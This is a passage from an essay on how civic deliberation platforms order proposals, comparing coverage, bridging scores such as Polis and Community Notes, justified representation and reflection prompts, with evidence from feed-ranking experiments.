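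The threshold should be chosen carefully, because a fixed number of approvals is hardest for the smallest groups to reach. If wheelchair users make up 2 per cent of a site's users, fifty random readers will include about one of them. A proposal for a ramp that matters only to wheelchair users may well get a single approval from those fifty people and fail. The council can avoid this by counting every verified resident's approval towards the threshold, even if the resident followed a link from a friend or an association. The approval rate should still exclude people who followed such links, since they are not a fair sample, but the threshold is only meant to show whether enough people share the concern.

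Links from friends bring back the problem of fake accounts, and a coverage order makes it worse. A fake account that approves only one proposal always counts in full, because it has approved nothing else on the list. The following table shows how many such accounts someone would need to lift a worthless proposal in the two examples.

| Order | To reach the top three (groups of 45, 35 and 20) | To reach second place (45 agree, 55 act alone) |
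|---|---|---|
| Approval | 46 | 46 |
| Harmonic weights | 23 | 23 |
| Fixed fraction of one third | 21 | 16 |
| Coverage | 21 | 2 |

An order that helps small groups get their proposals seen also helps anyone who can imitate such a group. Raising the threshold makes imitation harder but shuts out real groups that are too small to meet it. Ranking by cross-group approval, which gives high scores only to proposals with support in several opinion groups, would also make imitation harder, but it is a different standard and has its own disadvantages for minorities.

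Verifying identities helps more than any change to the formula. In Hausladen's simulation of Munich, an attacker needed 36 verified identities to get a weak proposal onto the shortlist of 20, or 25 if those identities could also reject rival proposals. That is only about 0.35 per cent of participants, but each identity must belong to a different real person, whereas a single account can post any number of comments. A council that requires only an email address to register has little protection against two fake accounts, let alone 21. Until it can check that each account belongs to a different resident, it would do better to keep the list shuffled.

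## Rewarding approval across groups without hiding minorities

Twenty-one fake accounts can lift a worthless proposal into the top three of a coverage order just by agreeing with one another. They would achieve much less under cross-group approval, often called bridging, because a proposal then also needs support from residents who usually disagree with its backers.

The software first sorts participants into opinion groups, usually from their votes. It then calculates the share of each group that approves each proposal, and combines these shares into one score per proposal, either by taking the lowest or by multiplying them. Suppose 1,000 residents have rated three proposals and fall into a group of 600 and a group of 400.

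| Proposal | Approvals | Group of 600 | Group of 400 | Lowest rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night bus | 730 | 95% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Cycle lane | 580 | 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Library roof | 530 | 55% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Sorting by approval would put the cycle lane second, but both cross-group scores put it last because hardly anyone in the smaller group wants it. The lowest-rate score puts the library roof first, since only the group that likes a proposal least affects that score. The product score puts the night bus first because near-unanimous support in one group makes up for lukewarm support in the other.

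Neither score depends on group size. The group of 400 counts as much as the group of 600, and a group of 20 would count as much as either if the software identified it as a group. Those 20 people could keep proposals they dislike away from the top, but they could not get a proposal there if nobody else liked it.

### How Polis finds common ground

Polis finds its groups from votes alone. Its developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

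1. Record each vote on a comment as +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Leave out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven comments, and fill the remaining gaps with each comment's average.
2. Draw a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together. The method, principal components analysis, finds the directions in which people's votes differ most.
3. Divide the people on the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly.
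4. For each group, estimate the chance that a member agrees with a comment as (1 + number who agreed) ÷ (2 + number who voted).
5. Multiply the estimates for all the groups.

Small and colleagues call the result group-aware consensus, while *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) calls it group-informed consensus. Suppose 38 of 48 voters in one group agree with a comment and 5 of 8 in the other. Adding 1 to the agreements and 2 to the votes in each group gives estimates of 39/50 and 6/10, which multiply to a score of about 0.47. These additions prevent hasty conclusions from a few votes. A group with a single vote, in favour, gets an estimate of two thirds instead of 100 per cent, and a group with no votes gets one half.

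Organisers can sort the final report by this score, but Polis doesn't use it to decide what people see while they vote. A separate formula sets the chance that a comment comes up next. It favours comments with wide support, comments that help to place people on the map, and new ones. The factor that boosts new comments falls from 9 for a comment without votes to 2 after fifteen votes. A comment that only one group likes can therefore still reach other people during the discussion.

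In 2015, facilitators in Taiwan used Polis for a discussion of whether to allow Uber to operate there. They invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and advertised on Facebook to reach a wider public. After moderation, there were 98 comments and 1,238 participants who had each cast at least seven votes. The participants split into groups for and against Uber, but both groups supported fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance for drivers. A comment's wording mattered a good deal. The group against Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but didn't dispute that the taxi service could improve.

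### Why agreement across groups might help dialogue

The Uber case shows why a designer might reward approval across groups. If a comment succeeds only when opponents accept it, its author has a reason to find out what they care about and to drop the insult about manners. Readers would learn that people on the other side share some of their aims. Both effects would promote the mutual understanding that dialogue is meant to produce.

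Small and colleagues hypothesized that showing groups their common ground would help settle deadlocked issues. The Uber discussion is consistent with this, but no comparison group discussed Uber without seeing the common ground. Two people can also approve the same sentence about fair regulation while meaning opposite things by "fair", and on a site without replies they may never notice. Cross-group approval is therefore better evidence of where a conversation could start than of mutual understanding.

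### What Community Notes shows

The largest test of the idea is the Community Notes programme on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays those that pass. Until February 2022, a note passed if a large enough majority of its raters found it helpful. X then switched to a method based on agreement between people who usually disagree.

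The basic model doesn't need a fixed list of groups. It places every rater and every note on one line and predicts each rating, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as a sum:

predicted rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

If raters at one end of the line like a note and those at the other end dislike it, the last term accounts for most of the pattern, and the note's helpfulness stays low. If both ends like the note, positions cannot explain the ratings, so its helpfulness rises. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X's core rule requires a note to have a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5, and sets some further conditions.

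Notes that win approval across groups do some good. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, found that posts received 46.1 per cent fewer reposts after a note appeared. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only 11.6 per cent, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared. ISD, a think tank, reports in *The trust consensus paradox* that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes.

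But X published only 91,670 (10.7 per cent) of the 857,256 notes that volunteers wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) show for four elections that the share of notes published is lower on divisive subjects.

| Election | Notes on the election that X displayed | All notes in the same weeks |
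|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams and impersonation did far better, at 39 per cent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the design causes the shortfall on polarising content, because an accurate note cannot pass while one side rejects it.

Notes can fail for lack of ratings as well as because of disagreement. The model pulls every note's helpfulness score towards zero, as if each note had started with about nine extra ratings of zero. A note with ten real ratings therefore needs an average of about 0.76, after adjustment for its raters' leniency and positions, while a note with fifty needs 0.47. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had met every other core condition and found that a third would pass if they kept getting similar ratings.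 Many would never get enough, because ratings often stop within days. The problem would be worse for a council with a few hundred users, where a low score might reflect too few readers rather than a lack of common ground.

It is also much easier to block a note than to promote one. In Laprevotte's tests of the existing rule, one established account could suppress 24.4 per cent of the notes it targeted, whereas five accounts working together could promote only 4 per cent. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) likewise finds that a minority of 5 to 20 per cent of raters can keep helpful notes they target hidden. Some notes disappear after X has displayed them, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) traces this partly to low ratings from people with opposing views. Requiring cross-group approval therefore makes it harder to promote a worthless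 proposal, but it also allows an organised group to block a good one.

X's model places people on a single line, so it can also hide disputes that do not follow that line. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that also barely divided people along the second line, but only 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most along it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But a model with one line cannot record that people at one end of the second division supported them, so people who rely on its output would not know there was a dispute.

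Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, found that contributors disagreed more often in the months after the new rule than in the months before, but less along party lines. The share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32 to 39 per cent, while a measure of how neatly they divided into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The pattern was similar among contributors who were active in both periods. Other things changed on the platform at the same time, so the new rule may not be the cause. Even if it is, more varied disagreement is only a modest gain for dialogue, since raters never answer one another.

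Some volunteers may agree because they are rewarded for it. They earn the right to write notes by rating other people's notes in line with the final verdict. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that people who expect such a reward will report what they think the verdict will be rather than what they believe, and that the pressure to do so is greatest on controversial content. A council could avoid this by not rewarding residents for matching the consensus.

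X puts a single note under a post for everyone to see, so it has good reason to require broad acceptance. But a list of proposals has room for many items, and not every one has to please everybody.

### Whose proposals disappear

Suppose 20 people in the larger group and 30 in the smaller one need the weekly language class, and nobody else in the neighbourhood of 1,000 residents has thought about it. The class gets 3 per cent approval in the larger group and 8 per cent in the smaller, and ranks below even the cycle lane. Its supporters are scattered across both groups, so they do not benefit from the weight given to each group. Polis would probably not put them in a group of their own, because it forms at most five groups, based on the largest differences in voting.

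Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, worry that ranking by cross-group approval may favour moderate comments over the views of people with stronger convictions. In their example, Celtics and Knicks fans share a site, and the only posts both sides like are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams. Ranking by cross-group approval would fill the page with posts about Allen and hide what most fans came to discuss.

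As a defender of bridging could reply, deliberation is meant to let supporters of the language class persuade the others, but they can do so only if the others read the proposal. Sorting by existing agreement draws the least attention to the views that most need explaining. It may also reduce conversation, because critical comments were the most likely to get replies in Barcelona's discussion of its strategic plan. This is a strong reason not to make cross-group approval the default order during discussion.

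### A guarantee for groups that share a view

Revel and colleagues, researchers at Meta, keep the score but add a constraint called justified representation. If a platform with n users selects k comments, then in every group of at least n/k users who all approve the same comment, at least one member must approve a selected comment.

The condition requires only one satisfied member per group, but it also applies to every subgroup that meets the threshold. Suppose 45 people approve the same comment and the threshold is 34. The platform cannot satisfy one of them and ignore the other 44, because those 44 are also a large enough group. At most 33 of the 45 can be left without a comment they approve. A list fails if n/k or more people who approve nothing on it all approve the same missing comment, and a council can check for this.

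Take six users, three red and three blue, and a platform that selects three comments.

| Comment | Reds who approve | Blues who approve | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red A | Blue A | 1/3 |
| 2 | Red A | Blue A | 1/3 |
| 3 | Red A | Blue A | 1/3 |
| 4 | Red B, Red C | None | 0 |
| 5 | None | Blue B, Blue C | 0 |

The lowest-rate score selects comments 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 1. Of the six users, only Red A and Blue A approve any of them.

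The threshold here is 6/3, or two users. Red B and Red C approve only comment 4, so the platform must select it. For the same reason, it must select comment 5 for Blue B and Blue C. Red A and Blue A also form a group of two, and any of the first three comments satisfies them. Selecting comments 4, 5 and one of the first three gives all six users a comment they approve, but lowers the total score from 1 to 1/3.

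### What the guarantee costs

Revel and colleagues measure the loss in total score with the "price of justified representation", which is the highest possible total score divided by the highest total achievable while satisfying the condition. A ratio of 1 means that the guarantee does not lower the highest achievable total. In the example, the ratio is 3.

The factor by which representing groups can reduce the total score depends on how comments are scored. If software scores comments by their text alone, this factor has no upper limit, because the software may score the comments that a group needs close to zero. If only comments that somebody approves can score above zero, the factor is at most k, the number of places. The lowest-rate score can reach this maximum, as it does with the six users. Edith Elkind and colleagues had shown earlier that for a plain count of approvals, the worst case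 grows only with the square root of k.

The price is much lower when opinion falls into a few groups and each group has at least one comment that all its members approve. The platform can then give one place to each group's shared comment, so that every user has a comment they approve, and fill the remaining places by score. With g groups and k places, the price is at most k/(k − g). For two groups, this limit is 8/6, or 1.33, with eight places and 1.11 with twenty. The limit does not apply to the six users because the three reds have no comment in common. The six users therefore form three groups of two, whose shared comments fill all three places.

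Real groups rarely agree unanimously, so Revel and colleagues prove a looser limit on the loss from the constraint for groups whose members' preferences scatter around a common ranking. This limit rises as the scatter grows. The loss is therefore smallest where people divide into a few tight camps, which is also where organisers are most likely to want bridging.

Revel and colleagues tested the idea on comments about campus protests. In the summer of 2024, a representative sample of Americans had answered ten questions on Remesh, a site where people write answers and vote on one another's. Each of the two sessions had about 300 participants, and most questions drew about 300 comments. For each question, the researchers selected eight comments by number of approvals, eight by the lowest approval rate among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants, and eight by a text classifier's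 rating for qualities such as curiosity, respect and reasoning.

They then repeated the selection with the constraint. Their algorithm first picks the comment that satisfies the most people, then keeps adding comments for people not yet satisfied by any chosen comment, until no large enough group is left out. It fills the remaining places by score.

| Score | Questions where the guarantee held without the constraint | People with no approved comment, before and after | Average price |
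|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 3 of 10 | 18% → 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest rate across political groups | 5 of 10 | 15% → 4% | 1.06 |
| Text classifier | 10 of 10 | 5% → 2% | 1.12 |

The paper's text gives the last price as 1.18, but its results for the ten questions average 1.12. The prices were low because one or two comments were enough to meet the guarantee on every question, which left at least six places for the highest-scoring comments. Representation also improved among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants, although the constraint uses no political labels.

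The results for single questions suggest that the guarantee accounts for only part of the improvement. On the question of how administrators had handled the protests, the lowest-rate selection already satisfied justified representation, yet 23 per cent of participants approved none of the selected comments. No group of 39 among them approved the same omitted comment, so the condition did not protect them. The algorithm reduced the figure to 2 per cent because its first stage searches for comments that satisfy as many people as possible, much as a coverage order does. A council that met the guarantee in some other way might see a smaller improvement.

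Surprisingly, the text classifier represented people best, although it uses no data on who approves what. Revel and colleagues suggest that respectful, well-reasoned comments may appeal to more kinds of people than comments chosen to bridge three political groups. But each participant had voted on only a small set of comments, and software had predicted the rest of their approvals. If the software tended to predict approval of longer comments, which the classifier also rates highly, the classifier's good result could be an artefact of those predictions. A text classifier may also give lower scores to people who write in dialect or in anger. Revel and colleagues re-ranked old comments, so nobody has yet observed how people behave when they see the new lists.

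### Does a size threshold fit the ideal of hearing everyone?

The 39 participants in that example are one eighth of 308, rounded up. With fewer places, the threshold is higher. The 100 users from the discussion of coverage were in groups of 45, 35 and 20. If the top of the list has three places, a group needs 34 members to be sure of representation. Two proposals from the largest group and one from the second satisfy the condition, which does not require a proposal for the group of 20. With five places the threshold falls to exactly 20, so one of the five must be a proposal that the smallest group approves. On a page of twenty proposals the threshold is 5 per cent of users, and wheelchair users who make up 2 per cent would need a list of fifty to be sure of representation.

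No rule can guarantee representation to every group of 25, because four such groups could want four different things and there are only three places. A rule could guarantee it to every group of 26, because three proposals that each satisfy 26 more people leave at most 22 without a proposal that satisfies them. The usual threshold of 34 is therefore higher than necessary, though even a threshold of 26 would leave out the group of 20.

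This shortage of places justifies limiting what a council promises, but not leaving people out when there is room for them, as there is here under a coverage order. A place on a discussion list gives people a chance to explain rather than a share of power, so a size threshold fits the ideal of hearing everyone only as a minimum that every list should meet.

This suggests using two separate lists for the neighbourhood session. The main list could follow a coverage order, with the threshold used to check that no large group has been left out. Proposals with high cross-group approval could go in a second list with a plain title such as "What different groups agree on". A meeting could start with that list without taking attention from the language class.

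The council would still have to decide who counts as a user, which Revel and colleagues leave open. With eight places and 1,000 registered residents, a group needs 125 members. If only the 300 residents who opened the discussion count, it needs 38. The smaller number suits a discussion better, since the other 700 have approved nothing that a list could represent. But the council should first find out whether they stayed away because the subject didn't interest them or because nobody told them about the discussion.

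## Judging whether the order of display can make people better citizens

A council can defend a coverage order, or a separate list of what different groups agree on, as a fair way to run a discussion, even if using the site doesn't make residents more open-minded. Janssens and Van De Putte leave open whether anyone could also defend a sorting method by arguing that it cultivates virtues in participants. They are sympathetic to the argument of *Nurturing Virtues with Digital Democratic Innovations* that platforms should cultivate virtues, but point out that the paper deals mostly with advanced features such as automatic translation, moderation and prompts to consider counterarguments. Every platform already has to put its proposals in some order, so using sorting for this purpose would take little extra effort if it worked.

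### How an order might change readers and authors

Take a homeowner who has never thought about language classes. A coverage order puts the proposal for a class near the top of her list. She reads it and weighs its reasons, and after enough encounters of this kind she starts looking for other people's reasons without any help from the site. This story depends on five assumptions:

1. She pays attention to proposals near the top.
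2. Some of them express views she does not already know or share.
3. She weighs these views instead of dismissing them.
4. Doing so repeatedly becomes a habit.
5. The habit lasts when nobody arranges a list for her, for example at a public meeting.

An order could also change authors. Suppose the resident who proposed the cycle lane sees it ranked last by cross-group approval because few people in the smaller group want it. She asks them why, learns that they fear losing the parking spaces that visiting carers use, and redraws the route. Next time she asks before she writes. For this to happen:

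1. She must notice that proposals with support in several groups rise.
2. She must be able to find out what put the other group off.
3. She must respond by meeting their concerns, although easier ways to win approval may exist.
4. She must come to care about those concerns even when visibility no longer depends on it.

Some orders show readers much more unfamiliar material than others. The table shows how many of the first three proposals come from outside the reader's group, for the groups of 45, 35 and 20.

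| Order | Reader in the group of 45 | Reader in the group of 35 | Reader in the group of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Proportional (harmonic weights) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Coverage | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Random (average) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The three proposals that an approval order shows to minorities all come from the largest group, and minorities have probably heard about them already. A random order does as well as a coverage order on average, but only because each group has the same number of proposals. If the largest group had written most of the proposals, a random order would mostly show that group's. Cross-group approval is the least promising order for readers, since it favours proposals that people in every group already like.

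### What happens when people see opposing views

No experiment has tested these assumptions on a deliberation platform. The closest evidence comes from American social media, where the opposing views are those of the other political party.

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random subset 11 dollars to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Before and after, the researchers asked participants ten policy questions to place them on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

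Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on average. For the 53 who could answer every weekly question about the messages, the estimated shift was 0.60 points. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but this change was too small to distinguish from chance.

The result is evidence against the simple idea that people warm to views they see often. It doesn't show that the Republicans failed to consider what they read, because someone can study the case for gun control carefully and end up surer that it is wrong. Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the shift, but they suggest that participants may have been reacting against elites. If so, a neighbour who explains why she needs a language class might get a better reception than a senator.

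Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, found a friendlier response on Facebook. Levy randomly offered people subscriptions to up to four liberal or four conservative news outlets. In slides from 2024, Levy reports that 48 per cent of those offered outlets from the opposing side took at least one. About two months after the offer, 17,130 people answered a second survey.

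The outlets' political leaning had no detectable effect on opinions, but it did affect how participants felt about the parties, which they rated on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between ratings of their own party and the other party was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered opposing outlets than among people offered like-minded ones. Adjusting for people who declined the offer raises this difference to 0.96 degrees. Because Levy compared these two groups, part of the difference may come from like-minded news widening the gap.

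Levy's measure of hostility also includes two questions that come close to measuring open-mindedness: how difficult people find it to see things from the other party's point of view, and how important they think it is to consider its perspective. According to the American Economic Association's *The Facebook filter bubble* (2021), Levy suspects that participants came to understand the other side's arguments better. That would support the assumption that readers weigh what they see, though a small change in a five-question index is weak evidence for it. Participants also visited opposing news sites more often, but their subscriptions were still putting posts from those outlets in their feeds, so we can't tell whether they would have sought out the sites on their own.

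### What happens when researchers reorder a feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing an order of display. The researchers recruited 1,256 American X users, who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed several of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. For one week, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

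Compared with their control groups, participants who saw 91 per cent fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party the day after the experiment, and those who saw 23 per cent more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer also made people less angry and sad while using the feed, but a survey afterwards found no clear difference in the emotions they associated with the week as a whole. Neither change significantly affected how much they posted, replied, shared or liked.

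So reordering can change feelings within a week. Here it worked by sparing people hostile posts, which is different from getting them to weigh an unfamiliar view. A council that already removes insults and contempt for groups would gain less from this kind of reordering.

In a much longer test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Three of the five designs won a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two. The table gives effects in standard deviations, compared with a control group that kept the platforms' usual order. Empathy was measured with two questions, much like Levy's, about seeing things from the other party's point of view.

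| Change to the feed | Hostility between parties | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts, lower toxic ones | −0.042* | 0.032 |
| Add news from balanced sources | −0.044* | −0.049 |
| Add posts that challenge political stereotypes | −0.020 | 0.027 |
| Raise constructive posts only | −0.015 | −0.004 |
| Add posts that both parties should like | −0.011 | 0.058 |
| All five together | −0.027* | 0.012 |

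Only the figures with an asterisk are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The combined fall in hostility would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Stray and colleagues had ten main outcomes, so one such result could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as Levy's and Piccardi's. Six months of altered feeds hardly changed empathy, the outcome that matters most for cultivating virtue. The margin of error makes an average gain in empathy above 0.07 standard deviations unlikely.

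The posts that both parties were expected to like come closest to cross-group approval. A language model predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post, and the lower prediction became the post's score. The scores used no real approvals, and the researchers did not systematically validate the predictions. The margin of error runs from a 0.046 fall in hostility to a 0.024 rise, so this design may have had no effect or may have reduced hostility as much as the best designs did.

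Posts that challenge stereotypes are closer to what a coverage order would show the homeowner. People who received them reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues suggest that people may dislike being contradicted, or that the new posts may have displaced ones they valued. Either explanation would matter to a council, because its visitors can leave after one page.

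### Why warmer feelings are not yet a virtue

These experiments measured policy opinions, feelings towards parties, self-reported empathy, and behaviour such as visiting news sites or liking posts. All of these can change while a person's character stays the same. For example, a resident who dislikes cyclists but reads their reasons carefully is more open-minded than one who likes everybody and reads nothing. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) reports that its reordering led people to perceive more respect, trustworthiness and interest. That is good for a comment section, but it doesn't show that the readers became more respectful themselves.

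A virtue also has to last, but none of the four field experiments followed people for weeks after a feed had returned to normal, so they barely test the assumptions about habit. A council's site has less opportunity to form a habit than a social media feed does. Bail's participants could see about 700 opposing messages in a month, and Piccardi's viewed an average of 158 posts a day. A resident who visits a consultation once and opens eleven proposals gets very little practice. But she can ask questions and get answers there, and reading to make a decision may exercise her judgement more than scrolling does.

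### Authors who write to be seen

We learn still less from the experiments about how ranking affects authors, because changing the feeds of a few thousand people gives nobody a reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect that journalists and politicians would adapt if a whole platform changed its ranking, and cite earlier research in which creators did adapt. But professionals post constantly and track how their posts perform, while someone who posts one proposal in six weeks has little chance to learn from its position.

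Even if authors did adapt, a sceptic could say that they were only being strategic. The woman who redraws the cycle lane, the sceptic would add, does it to move her proposal up the list, so she isn't really being considerate.

Aristotle offers a reply in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he argues that we become just by doing just acts, as we learn the lyre by playing it, and that good lawmakers make citizens good by forming their habits. Beginners therefore do not need the right motive. A person who consults her opponents for selfish reasons may find that they raise sensible objections, and later consult them because she wants to learn from them.

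But Aristotle also observes that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, so it matters what the author practises. Instead of redrawing the route, she could remove the map and rename her proposal "Better streets for everyone". This might win over the smaller group just as well with far less work, and the score would not distinguish between the two changes. Authors who learned this would be practising vagueness. Others might drop an important but unpopular point, though courage is also a deliberative virtue. A council can make evasion harder by requiring a location and a cost for each proposal, and can make consideration easier by letting opponents explain their objections. Much of any improvement would then be due to those rules rather than to the order of display.

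Aristotle also requires that a virtuous person know what she is doing and choose it for its own sake. About three-quarters of Piccardi's participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. A reader who becomes friendlier without knowing why has not chosen to, so a council that hopes to cultivate virtue should explain what its display order is for. *Technology and Civic Virtue* recommends virtue ethics for evaluating systems that may target people's ethical and political dispositions, such as social credit scores. Residents could reasonably resent being subjected to anything similar without being told, so the council owes them that explanation anyway.

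### How far each order can claim to cultivate virtue

There is no case that sorting by date makes people better citizens, since it rewards only good timing. The case for sorting by approval is almost as weak, because it lets the largest group avoid other people's views and rewards authors for pleasing that group. A proportional order does somewhat better on both counts. A random order shows readers a variety of views but gives authors no incentive.

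Coverage has the strongest case for making readers better citizens. It also gives authors a reason to look for people whose needs nobody else has raised, which is a more attractive habit than writing vaguely. Cross-group approval gives authors the strongest incentive to think about opponents, but it also carries the highest risk of bland writing. The claim that either method improves character is a reasonable hypothesis without direct evidence. A council should therefore choose between them on fairness, and should not give up any inclusion for an improvement in character that nobody has observed.

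An experiment on readers could randomly assign each visitor one order and keep it through several consultations over a year. Some months later, the organisers would invite everyone to a consultation on a new subject, where they would all see a shuffled list of proposals. The organisers would count how many proposals from opposing groups people chose to read, and ask them to state an opponent's reasons in terms that the opponent accepts. If people who had used a coverage order did no better than the rest, the claim that this order improves readers would fail.

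Testing how the order affects authors requires assigning each order to whole towns, because an author's visibility depends on the order everyone else sees. After a year under different orders, all the towns would switch to a shuffled list. Residents who did not know a proposal's origin could then judge whether it met their group's concerns.

Both experiments would have to be large. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a simple comparison needs about 16/d² people in each group. That is 400 people per group for an effect of 0.2, but nearly 18,000 for one of 0.03, which is about the size of the fall in hostility on social media. An experiment on a neighbourhood site with 1,000 visitors could not detect an effect that small. An experiment on Decidim might, if enough of the cities that use it agreed to take part.

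## Prompting participants to reflect

A coverage order can put the language class near the top of the homeowner's list, but she can still scroll past it or approve it without reading the reasons. A designer who adds a prompt tries to get her to think while she reads a proposal or writes a comment.

In *Nurturing Virtues with Digital Democratic Innovations*, Mikhaylovskaya and Rouméas suggest two features that prompt participants to reflect. AI prompts would challenge participants' views to encourage open-mindedness, and a section for personal stories would encourage empathy. Other designers have tried pauses, lists of points for and against, and suggested rewordings.

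| Device | What a resident might see | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | "Would you like to reread your comment before posting?" | She notices what she wrote in haste |
| Points for and against | Two columns to fill in, as on the discussion site ConsiderIt | She thinks about trade-offs |
| Challenging question | "Why might a neighbour oppose this?" | She finds gaps in her own view |
| Personal story | An account by someone who needs the language class | She imagines another person's situation |
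| Suggested rewording | A politer version of her comment | She drops the insult and keeps the objection |

Scholars disagree about whether thinking alone helps. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews the arguments. The political theorist Robert Goodin held that much of deliberation happens "within", as a person weighs considerations and imagines how things look to others. He and Simon Niemeyer found that members of citizens' juries changed their attitudes more while gathering information and reflecting than during formal discussion. But Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reason mainly to defend their positions to others, and that someone thinking alone tends to collect reasons for what she already believes because nobody is there to object.

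The wording of the question may determine which of these happens. Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain step by step how a policy would work, instead of listing reasons for supporting it. People realised they understood the policy less well than they had thought, and their views became less extreme. On the neighbourhood site, "How would the night bus run, and who would pay for it?" might therefore do more good than "Why do you want a night bus?"

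### What prompts change in a comment

*Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024) reports an experiment on pauses. A hundred people had between one and five minutes to write at least 30 words about a four-day working week. The site hid the "Submit" button until the last ten seconds and posted the comment automatically when time ran out.

| Minutes allowed | Average words | Average number of arguments |
|---|---|---|
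| 1 | 31 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 47 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 71 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 74 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 77 | 3.4 |

The gains level off after three minutes, about the average time people took in a trial without a timer. People given one minute barely reached the required length, so they probably ran out of time. The experiment therefore shows that rushing makes comments worse, but not that a forced wait improves the comment of someone who has already finished.

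A second experiment, with 72 people, compared four ways of slowing writers down: a fixed time of three and a half minutes, a reminder to review the comment, a comparison with how long others had taken, and an alert. Comment quality did not differ between the four methods. Every participant got one of them, so we cannot tell whether any was better than no intervention. Participants found the simple reminder the most helpful, which is a modest reason for a council to prefer it.

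In *Nudge for Deliberativeness*, Menon, Zhang and Perrault (2020) tested changes to the comment box. They asked 80 people in Singapore, nearly all of them students, to answer a post that criticised immigration. Some saw one box and others saw three, one each for their position, explanation and evidence. Some saw a bar that filled up as they typed, and some first had to say whether they would like the post's author to reply. The researchers tried every combination of the three features.

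| Feature | Words, with and without it | Arguments for and against, with and without it |
|---|---|---|
| Three boxes | 143 and 106 | 6.40 and 5.15 |
| Word-count bar | No clear difference | 6.50 and 5.05 |
| Question about a reply | 106 and 143 | No clear difference |

The question about a reply was meant to make writers think of the person they were answering, but it shortened their comments by a quarter. Menon and colleagues suspect that the question made people afraid of being judged. A council that wants dialogue should test even a friendly-looking question before adding it.

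Prompts can also give people something to think about. In *Help Me Reflect*, Yeo, Lim and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-3.5 write three kinds of prompt for a discussion of violent video games. Personas presented the views of invented people of various ages and occupations, stories put the issue into a narrative, and "temporal" prompts asked participants to think back over their own lives. The researchers divided 120 people among the three kinds of prompt and a control group without prompts, and two coders scored the comments.

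| | No prompt | Persona | Story | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that gave more than one side | 24% | 70%* | 54%* | 30% |
| Average number of themes | 2.6 | 3.8* | 3.2 | 3.8* |
| Justification (0–3) | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Asterisks mark statistically significant differences from the group without prompts. Personas did best overall, but they showed participants the opinions of several invented people, and participants could write a balanced comment by repeating those opinions.

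The low justification score for temporal prompts should also be interpreted carefully, because ten people in that group wrote about their own experience, compared with one in the control group, and the coding scheme classed personal experience as an "inferior" justification. Lynn Sanders objected to this slant when she defended testimony. If the council wants to hear from the woman whose mother fell on the pavement, a question about her own life may be its best prompt, even if it lowers the average score.

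In all three studies, the researchers measured what people wrote. A resident can fill in both columns because the site shows them, without changing what she believes.

### When a chatbot asks the questions

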